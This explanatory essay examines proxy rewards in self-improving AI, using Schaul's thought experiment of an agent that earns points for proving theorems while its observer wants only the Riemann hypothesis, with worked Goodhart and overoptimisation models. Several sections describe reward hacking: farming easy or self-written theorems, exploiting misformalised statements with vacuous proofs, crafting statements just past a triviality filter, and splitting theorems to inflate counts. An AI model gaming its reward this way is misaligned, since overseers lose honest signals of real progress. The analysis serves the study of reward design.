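# Proxy rewards in self-improving systems: the gap between a reward for verified results and the observer's true goal

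## A closed system, its observer and the reward that stands in for the goal

A proxy reward is a score used in training an AI system as a stand-in for the result somebody wants. For example, a tutoring program might earn a point whenever a pupil finishes an exercise, when its owner wants the pupil to understand algebra. The points and the understanding usually rise together, but the points can also rise without the understanding, for instance when the program learns to set exercises that anyone can finish.

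The problem is worse in a system that improves itself. It produces its own training data and scores, so it can run without an outside observer to notice when the scores stop reflecting the goal. One hope is to use only rewards that a machine can verify. Mathematics is the usual example, because a computer can check a proof line by line and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result.

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this hope with a small imagined example. An agent earns one point for every new theorem it proves, while an outside observer cares about only one theorem, the Riemann hypothesis. The work is a position paper that offers definitions and arguments but no experiments.

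### Agent, system and observer

Schaul defines a closed system as one with no inputs or outputs. The system contains an agent, which has its own inputs and outputs and changes over time. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance and does nothing else. If performance keeps improving by the observer's standard, Schaul calls the pair of system and observer an improvement process.

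The observer can assess the agent by watching its ordinary work or by testing a copy of it. Either way, the result stays outside the system, so the original agent never learns it.

Self-improvement adds one requirement, that the agent's own outputs influence what it learns from later. A program that plays a board game against itself is the standard example, since every game becomes training data for the next. When the agent can also read the kind of thing it writes, its outputs can become its inputs, and the improvement is recursive. Schaul's name for recursive self-improvement in language is Socratic learning, after the philosopher's habit of seeking knowledge through conversation without going out to look at the world. (Agents that can rewrite their own code are a further step, with problems of their own.)

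### Learning from reward

Much of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probabilities.

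In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, or verifier, determines the reward. For example, a model might write eight attempted proofs of a mathematical statement, of which the verifier accepts two. Those two get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The update then slightly adjusts the model's weights so that text like the two accepted attempts becomes more probable, and the process repeats with the next problem. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned in roughly this way, according to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*.

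Schaul lists three conditions for self-improvement in a closed system: feedback, coverage and scale. He calls them "necessary" in the heading, and in the abstract he also claims that an agent that meets all three can master any desired capability.

Feedback directs what the agent learns, and it has to stay consistent with the observer's standard as the agent changes. It also has to carry enough information to learn from, which rules out rewards that are too rare, too delayed or too noisy.

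Coverage means that the agent must keep encountering data from every area the observer cares about. An agent that generates its own data can drift into a narrow part of its subject, and good feedback alone will not correct this. For example, a reward that always ranks the better proof above the worse one does not help if the agent never writes the better one.

Scale is a matter of capacity, computing power and time. Schaul sets it aside as a practical and perhaps temporary constraint, arguing that fairly simple methods have repeatedly solved hard problems once they had enough experience and computing power. He regards feedback and coverage, however, as limits in principle.

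### The Riemann example

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow but are irregularly spaced. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the true count varies above and below that estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of the difference to the inputs at which a function called the zeta function equals zero. He hypothesized that all of these inputs, apart from a well-understood "trivial" family, lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, where the real part is one-half. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that, if the hypothesis is true, the count of primes stays as close to the estimate as possible.

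In Schaul's example the observer asks a yes-or-no question: has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned up? The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. Alongside it the closed system holds:

- a proof verifier, such as Lean
- a collection C of theorems or conjectures
- a collection L of lemmas (helper theorems) or subgoals, empty at first
- a reward of +1 for each verified new proof of a statement in C.

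The agent may write proofs, run the verifier on them, formulate new statements and add those statements to L. Adding an entry to L brings no reward by itself, but it can lead to reward later if the entry makes something in C easier to prove. This gives the agent a reason to collect reusable lemmas. In Schaul's story, the agent proves a growing share of C, and verified mathematics expands until it reaches the Riemann hypothesis. The observer is then satisfied and stops the system.

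That ending requires the frontier to grow in the right direction, but the reward has no term for direction. If the Riemann hypothesis is in C, proving it earns one point, the same as proving the easiest statement in C. The observer's score can still be 0 after the system has earned ten thousand points.

The Riemann hypothesis was still open when Schaul wrote. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Another group at Anthropic soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several checking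 tools on this shorter version and found no errors.

Official recognition is a slower business. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, welcomes the formally verified proof while expecting an "arduous" journey to rigorous human understanding. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the institute has not decided about the money, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

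The observer's question now has an answer, but it did not come from a closed system. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right situation before Claude outpaced him. A person chose the target and the first approach, and Schaul's system has no such person. Schaul's example still works as a thought experiment, since any other open problem could replace the Riemann hypothesis.

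### Why the reward has to be a proxy

By definition, a closed system needs a proxy for the true goal, because that goal belongs to the observer, whose judgement cannot enter the system. The agent must therefore learn from a critic already inside the system. A critic is any part of the system that scores the agent's outputs, such as a reward function or a store of past preferences.

The builders could put the observer's question into the system before closing it, by rewarding only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That reward would match the goal far better, but the agent would receive zero after zero, with nothing to distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one. Schaul's feedback condition rules out a reward that sparse. Rewarding every theorem in C fixes the sparseness, but it also rewards results the observer never asked for. Even the single-theorem reward would be a proxy, since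 it would depend on somebody having written the hypothesis correctly in the verifier's language.

Pursuing the right theorem would not be enough to make an agent safe either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware for the job. Unlike Schaul's agent, which may never get to the theorem, Bostrom's agent pursues the one its owner named, but in a way the owner would never have accepted.

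Schaul finds similar trade-offs in how developers train language models. Next-word prediction keeps a model tied to real text, but only loosely to what its users need. Human preferences match what people want by definition, but people have to keep supplying them, so the system is no longer closed. Developers can close it again by training a reward model on stored preferences, but the agent can exploit that model.

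Reinforcement learning has a reputation for correcting itself, and within limits it deserves it. An agent with a bad habit tries alternatives, some of them pay better, and the habit fades. The correction stops at the reward, however. Write r(y) for the reward on an output y, and u(y) for the worth of that output to the observer. Training changes the policy π so as to raise

J(π) = E[r(y)],

the average reward over the outputs y that π produces. The quantity u does not occur in this expression. Suppose that the verifier wrongly accepts some output, so that r = 1 while u = 0. In the simplest form of the update, training pushes up the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward, so the faulty output gets the same weight as a genuine proof. More training makes the agent better at whatever r pays for, mistakes included.

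Schaul makes the same point in words. An agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself, so whoever sets up the system has to get the feedback right. He thinks the most common pitfall is a badly designed critic or reward function that becomes exploitable over time. This is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow "language games", each with a reliable score, instead of one universal game.

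He is less worried about mathematics. In a footnote to the Riemann example, he says that a domain with verifiable feedback avoids most of the feedback challenge, and so does not fully represent Socratic learning. He gives no evidence for this, and his argument needs none, because the example is only meant to make the definitions concrete. But it is an empirical claim, and a strong one if builders are to rely on it. Whether it is true depends first on what a verifier checks.

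### What Lean and its kernel do

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, as a tool for writing mathematically precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds a large body of mathematics that has already passed Lean's checks. A user writes a formal statement, which is a theorem in Lean's language, and then a proof of it.

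Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes Lean's elaborator as a large, extensible program that translates the user's shortcuts and automated steps into a minimal underlying theory. Lean's small kernel only checks the translated proof, step by step, against the rules of the logic. It still checks any bad proof that the elaborator lets through. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes.

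Xataka compares Lean's kernel to an auditor, who does not need to know the business, only whether the accounts balance. The comparison is good, and it also shows the kernel's limit. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, but will not compile a proof of it.

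In Schaul's system, this slip would only lose the agent a point, because no valid proof exists. A slip in the other direction would help the agent. If the formal statement accidentally includes an assumption that no number satisfies, the statement is vacuously true, and a two-line proof earns the same +1 as a proof of the real theorem.

### Valid, faithful, relevant

A rewarded proof serves the observer only if it meets three conditions. The proof must be valid, with every step following by the rules of the logic. Its formal statement must be faithful, meaning the same as the intended mathematical statement; an unfaithful one is called a misformalisation. The theorem must also be relevant to the observer's goal, here as a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The verifier's acceptance is strong evidence of validity, much weaker evidence of faithfulness, and no evidence of relevance.

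The certification of Alpöge's proof involved separate checks for validity and faithfulness. For validity, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof. For faithfulness, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Nobody had to test relevance, because the theorem itself was the goal.

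Even there, relevance depends on the observer. If Schaul's observer had a yes-or-no question, it could have stopped the system on 21 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute also wants the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and by that standard much of the work remains.

Some invented numbers show how the losses multiply. Suppose that the agent has collected 1,000 points, and that its proofs pass the three tests at these rates:

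| Test | Share that passes (invented) | Proofs left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 99% | 990 |
| Faithful | 90% of the valid | 891 |
| Relevant | 2% of the valid and faithful | about 18 |

The proxy reward is 1,000, but only about 18 of those points come from results the observer can use (1,000 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.02 = 17.8). For an observer with a yes-or-no standard, even those results have no value until they form a finished proof.

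Of the other 982 accepted proofs, ten are invalid and 99 prove a misformalised statement. These 109 are accepted errors, outputs that the verifier accepts although they fail the intended task. Their fraction of everything the verifier accepted is the hacked share, q = 0.109. The remaining 873 are sound, correctly stated theorems that this observer has no use for, and no improvement in the verifier would remove them. At these rates, a perfect kernel would raise the useful count from 17.8 to 18.0, perfect formalisation would raise it to 19.8, and doubling the relevant share to 4% would raise it to 35.6.

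The reward can also rise while the agent does worse on the true goal. If the agent turns to easier statements and collects 2,000 points, but only 0.5% of its sound theorems are relevant, its reward doubles while the number of useful theorems halves to about 9. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the proxy at the expense of the true goal, and here the agent needed no faulty proofs to do it.

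In practice, such rates will vary a great deal with the set-up. AlphaProof's developers had too few formal problems, so they trained a network to translate about a million problems into Lean, and ZME Science reports that many of the translations were imperfect. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 (13%) came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, by the count in Xena. OpenAI never claimed that the code did so, and the 13% is not an estimate of how often formalisation fails in training.

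The share of relevant results can be far higher than 2% when somebody sets the target. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems on the way to a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and used 29,500 of them, or 97%. The agents were formalising a theorem that mathematicians had already proved, which must have helped a good deal in choosing lemmas. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. An observer who had hoped for new mathematics would have counted almost none of those 29,500 theorems as useful.

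## Why maximising a proxy pulls it away from the goal

An agent that doubles its proof count while halving its useful output is a new case of a problem that the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he said that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (paraphrased in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). Neither version explains when the measure fails or how badly, and machine learning researchers have since tried to be more exact.

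### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies two at a time. Write P(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns from the proxy, and G(π) for its average worth by the true goal. The two measures are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, A and B, for which

P(A) > P(B) and G(A) < G(B).

A proxy is hackable if the set of options contains a pair, A and B, where switching from B to A raises the proxy reward but makes the result worse on the true goal. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never makes the result worse.

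The proof count can rank two policies in the opposite order from the observer's goal. Suppose policy A leads an agent to prove 900 routine theorems in C, while policy B leads it to prove eleven theorems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. A earns 900 points and B earns 11, but by the observer's yes-or-no standard A scores 0 and B scores 1. This can happen even if every proof is valid and every statement faithful.

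Skalse and colleagues prove that even a more careful reward almost never avoids such pairs on the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. The only exceptions are when either the proxy or the true reward is constant, so that every policy does equally well by it, and when the two are equivalent, so that they rank all policies in the same order. A constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, and most builders can't write down an equivalent one, because it would have to rank every policy as the observer would.

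The proof relies on a policy's visit counts, which record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is the sum of each count times the reward for that action, so P and G are both linear functions of these counts. If a policy gives every action at least some probability, small changes to it can move the counts in any direction open to the agent. Unless the two functions agree up to scale, one of those directions raises P and lowers G, and a short step along it gives a reversed pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from the slopes of the two measures, without assuming linearity, and extends it to agents that plan with a faulty model of their surroundings.

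A finite set of policies, however, may not contain that short step. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. The proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies. The proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two, because a policy with a higher proxy score gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom and loses at most one by skipping the kitchen.

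The robot can also act at random. If it cleans the attic half of the time and does nothing else, it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's reward. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, although neither reward function has changed.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. If the true reward changes gradually, two policies must tie before they swap places in the ranking. Stopping at the first such tie gives a proxy that treats those two policies as equal but reverses no ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they did, a tie between two policies with different visit counts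 would make every policy tie. Even with this condition, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proof count is still hackable because it ranks A and B in the wrong order.

A language model samples its text at random, so it is closer to the second robot. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score near the maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Schaul's example meets these assumptions if proofs have a maximum length and the situation includes a record of everything proved so far. The record is needed because only new proofs earn a point.

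### Agreement at the optimum

The proof count and the observer's question rank A and B differently, but the best possible policy is the same under both. If C contains the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is provable, an agent that could prove everything provable in C would earn the highest possible count and satisfy the observer. The two measures can conflict for agents that cannot yet do this.

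How much this matters depends on how much computing each proof takes. Suppose a routine proof takes one unit and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes 890. With a budget of 900 units, the agent can follow policy A and prove 900 routine theorems, or follow policy B and prove ten of them plus the hypothesis. Choosing B means giving up 890 points to earn one. If C holds 5,000 routine theorems, an agent that maximises its count will prove all of them first and will prove the hypothesis only if its budget is at least 5,890 units. An observer with a budget of 3,000 units gets 3,000 routine theorems and no proof of the hypothesis, although 890 units would have been enough to prove it. If somebody keeps adding routine statements to C, the agent will keep proving those before the hypothesis.

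These figures are invented, and they leave out the main reason for optimism in Schaul's story, which is that earlier proofs make later ones easier. If the first 1,000 routine theorems supplied lemmas that cut the effort of proving the hypothesis from 890 units to 50, proving them first would still be a detour (1,050 units in total), but a modest one. If several hard targets all needed the same lemmas, proving the routine theorems first would be the sensible route. Whether maximising the count leads towards the goal therefore depends largely on how much routine mathematics helps with the hard problem, which the reward does not measure.

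### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

A hackable proxy can, by definition, rank two policies in the wrong order, but the definition doesn't explain how an agent or its builders come to choose the worse one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that often occur together, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the builders run a thousand copies of the agent, give each a random batch of statements from C, and keep the copy with the highest count. Each count reflects both ability that the observer values and luck in the draw, so choosing the highest count selects for both.

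The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the score be S = V + N, where V is the value and N is the noise, both measured from their averages so that each has mean zero. Assume that they are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a measure of spread. Given a total score of s, nothing distinguishes V from N, so each must have the same expected size. The two expected sizes add up to s, which gives

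E[V | S = s] = s/2.

A copy that scores 40 points above the average is therefore, on average, only 20 points better. For unequal variances, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which with zero means becomes

E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)).

If the noise has three times the variance of the value, the same copy is only 10 points better.

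*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it. The correction shrinks every score by the same factor without changing the ranking, so the top scorer is still the best choice, even though it will fall short of its original score.

That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values, the relationship between score and true value can turn negative among the top scores, so that choosing a higher score means choosing a worse item.

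For example, suppose a critic scores theorems by their importance, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are exactly right except that a glitch adds 100 points to one theorem in a thousand, regardless of its importance. A theorem that scores 3 almost certainly has an importance of 3, which is unusually high. The theorems that score near 100 all have the glitch, and their average importance is 0, the same as for theorems picked at random. As a search for high scores goes from moderate to exhaustive, it therefore stops finding important theorems and starts finding ones with the glitch.

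Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves the system outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Human mathematicians, or agents early in training, who prove more theorems may well also get further with hard problems, because both require a wide range of methods. But at a million theorems, the count could depend mostly on how fast an agent produces variations on a few easy patterns. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolating within data and extremal failure to extrapolating beyond it. It also warns that extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since the change can be sharp. Measurements made in the ordinary range would give the builders little warning.

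In causal failure, the person relying on a measure changes it directly and so breaks its connection with the goal. Suppose the builders find that earlier runs with high counts also made the most progress on hard problems. Good search methods caused both. The builders then add ten thousand easy statements to C, and the counts go up. The agent's search is no better, so a high count is no longer evidence of progress. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' marks, which doesn't improve their learning and makes the marks useless as a measure of it.

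Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. The incentive itself can create these aims, as in the possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Training gives the agent in Schaul's system an aim in much the same way, by rewarding it for finding misformalised statements with short proofs. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone. Fixing one such statement may not help for long, because the agent keeps searching for anything that is still rewarded.

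### When the proxy leaves something out

Under regressional failure with normal noise, more optimisation is never harmful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world in which more optimisation must eventually do harm, even though the proxy contains no noise and only leaves out part of the goal.

In one model of this problem, the state of the world has L attributes. A person values all of them, but the agent's proxy includes only some. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

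The first result is that if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy rewards. That would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

The second result is that, under the right conditions, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring the person below any given level of worth, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of worth must form a compact set.) Roughly speaking, diminishing returns satisfy this condition: the more there is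 of an attribute, the less the person gains from more of it relative to the resources it takes. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, an agent can optimise some incomplete proxy without that guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content, and their numbers transfer easily to a library of proofs. Let the observer value four attributes: the number of theorems, their relevance to the Riemann hypothesis, how reusable they are and how easy they are to read. The total worth is the sum of the four. Limited computing time means that their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy rewards only the number of theorems, and whatever resources are left over go equally to the other three attributes:

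| Number of theorems (the proxy) | Each of the other three | Total worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The units are arbitrary. At first, a higher proxy is good for the observer, who does want some theorems. The total worth peaks at 5, then halves as the proxy doubles. Most of this loss comes late, as the total worth falls by 1.6 units from 5 to 8 and by another 8.4 from 8 to 10.

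Schaul's example does not meet all the theorem's assumptions, because his observer has a yes-or-no goal and the theorem requires a worth that rises continuously with every attribute. Proved results also stay proved, so progress towards the Riemann hypothesis can stop but is unlikely to reverse, whereas unlimited losses require a worth that can keep falling. The assumption of a shared budget still applies, since an agent that spends computing time on easy points cannot also spend it on the hypothesis. One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for a person to replace the proxy regularly, but a closed system has no such person.

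### Measurements of overoptimisation

The rise and fall in the table follows from assumptions about worth and resources. Gao and colleagues tried to measure the same pattern in language models. In 2022, developers commonly trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers and then optimised a language model against it. Testing how well this worked would have required many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

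They compared two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward and training changes the model. For both, they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the original model, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and took its square root, d. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, closely followed these curves:

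- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The numbers α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is how quickly the gold score improves and β is how quickly overoptimisation reduces that improvement. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the whole gain is gone by d = α/β.

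Suppose that α = 2 and β = 0.5 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 2 when d = 2 and returns to zero when d = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when n is about 150, and the gain disappears when n is about 24 million. With these invented numbers, a developer could pass the peak quite quickly but would have to sample far more answers to lose the whole gain.

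Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

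If regressional failure with normal noise were the only cause, the gold score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Since it fell after its peak, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was not normally distributed or another kind of Goodhart failure was involved.

These experiments are four years old and used models from the GPT-3 series. The gold standard was a reward model too, so the curves show one model's scores diverging from another's. A proof checker's kernel applies fixed rules and does not learn from comparisons, so there is no reason to expect its mistakes to grow along the same curve. The results apply more directly to a system that trains its own critic, for example to predict which theorems are important.

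The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward collapsed, while the proxy kept rising. A developer who expected a gradual decline like those in Gao's curves would not have predicted the collapse.

In more recent theory, too, moderate optimisation can help where extreme optimisation harms. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Their argument is mathematical and does not test the formulas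 Gao and colleagues fitted, but the pattern is similar despite very different premises. Bostrom's agent, which turns the solar system into hardware for the Riemann hypothesis, is an extreme example of the kind of catastrophe they mean. A truly closed system could not do this because it has no outputs.

### From hackable to hacked

None of these results shows that a particular training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem shows that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, but training may never come near that pair.

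Training on a hackable proxy can still raise the goal. Suppose that the builders can change a policy in two ways, by amounts x and y. The proxy rises by x, and the goal rises by x + y. A change of x = 1 and y = −2 raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the goal by 1, so the proxy is hackable. But training that always takes the steepest step up the proxy would increase x and leave y unchanged, which would raise the goal by the same amount without anyone having planned it. If the goal rose by y − x instead, the same step would lower it.

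Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results. Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues thought in 2022 that developers had usually avoided the problem in practice by taking some care.

They also concede that their definition is probably too strict, because it treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the goal alike. Behaviour with a high proxy score and a bad result is dangerous, since training searches for high scores. It matters less if the proxy gives a low score to a complicated behaviour with an excellent result, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, because the agent was unlikely to discover that behaviour anyway.

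The Riemann example shows that this second case is more serious than it sounds. Policy B is a complicated behaviour with a low proxy score and an excellent result, and the only one the observer wants. Training on the proof count may miss Policy B even if it never does any damage.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the strict definition too restrictive, and proposes judging a proxy by the result of optimising it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) restate the idea in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The result is compared with a reference policy, such as the agent before training. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that this policy visits, but may differ from it by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

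By that definition, an agent that goes from 18 useful theorems to 9 while its reward doubles has hacked the reward. Its reward correlates with usefulness because a rejected proof is never useful and an accepted one sometimes is. With Schaul's yes-or-no observer, an untrained agent that never proves the Riemann hypothesis always has a true reward of 0. The correlation between proof count and true reward is therefore undefined, and training can't lower the true reward. The proof count is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but with this observer nobody could show that an agent had hacked it by the later definition.

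Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a policy can fall far short of the best possible result and still be worth having. They propose calling a policy detrimental only if it does worse than the baseline value, which is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that proves 900 routine theorems and stops leaves the question of Schaul's observer open, so the observer ends up at the baseline, apart from the cost of the computing.

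## What a count of proofs rewards: easy, repeated and unimportant theorems

Even if the proof checker never makes a mistake and every formal statement is faithful, the count of proofs can still be misleading. How misleading it can be depends on how much easier some theorems are to prove than others.

### Why easy theorems win

Take an agent with 1,000 hours of computing time and two kinds of statement to work on. An attempt at an easy theorem takes one hour and succeeds 90% of the time. An attempt at a hard lemma, the kind that might help with the Riemann hypothesis, takes 200 hours and succeeds 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others:

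- easy theorems: 1,000 attempts × 0.9 = 900 points
- hard lemmas: 5 attempts × 0.1 = 0.5 points.

An hour on easy theorems therefore earns 1,800 times as much reward as an hour on hard lemmas. Training widens the gap because the agent learns from its successes. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five attempts at hard lemmas fail, which leaves the agent with no proofs to learn from after 1,000 hours.

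The builders could give more points for harder theorems. In this example, a hard lemma would have to be worth 1,800 points to match the easy ones. The builders would also need a way to tell how hard a statement is. Difficulty isn't what the observer wants either, since a pointless calculation with very large numbers can take as long as proving a useful lemma.

A fixed collection C limits how much reward the agent can earn from easy theorems. Suppose that C contains only 600 easy statements, and that the agent can retry a failed proof with the same chance of success. Each easy proof takes 1/0.9 hours on average, so the agent finishes all 600 after about 667 hours. After that, it can earn points only from hard statements. Each of those takes 2,000 hours on average, so the agent can expect to earn only about 0.17 of a point in the remaining 333 hours. But it is now working on the hard lemmas,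 and with another 10,000 hours it could expect to prove five of them.

### How the easy income can continue

If the agent can add statements to C, that limit disappears. Schaul's agent can add them only to L, but builders have a good reason to relax this rule. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, argue that an agent trained on a fixed set of theorems is limited by the set's difficulty and soon runs out of unproved statements it can prove. They let their agent write its own statements so that it can keep improving without more data.

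If each of those statements earned a point, the agent in the example could spend its last 333 hours proving new easy ones and earn another 300 points, compared with 0.17 points from hard lemmas. It could prove that n + 1 is greater than n, then that n + 2 is, and so on.

One precaution is to reject statements that the library already covers. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system that does this with the Lean command `exact?`, which looks for an existing theorem that proves the new statement. The search includes Mathlib, the theorems the system has generated and the conjectures it has accepted. Another kind of filter removes statements that a standard automatic tool can prove unaided. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that LeanConjecturer, a system that used both kinds of filter, generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files, and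 that 3,776 of the conjectures (31%) were valid and non-trivial.

"Non-trivial" here means only that the tool failed to find a proof. An agent that can see where the tool fails could write statements slightly too hard for it, and each would pass. These filters are worth having because they stop the crudest ways of farming the reward, but they don't measure whether a theorem is useful to anyone.

Splitting a theorem can also increase the count. A statement about every whole number from 1 to 100 can become 100 statements about one number each. In Schaul's system the pieces would go into L and earn nothing, so splitting increases the reward only if the rules also count the pieces.

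A total can also be inflated unintentionally. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, because the collection included some problems in several parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven problems unambiguously resolved.

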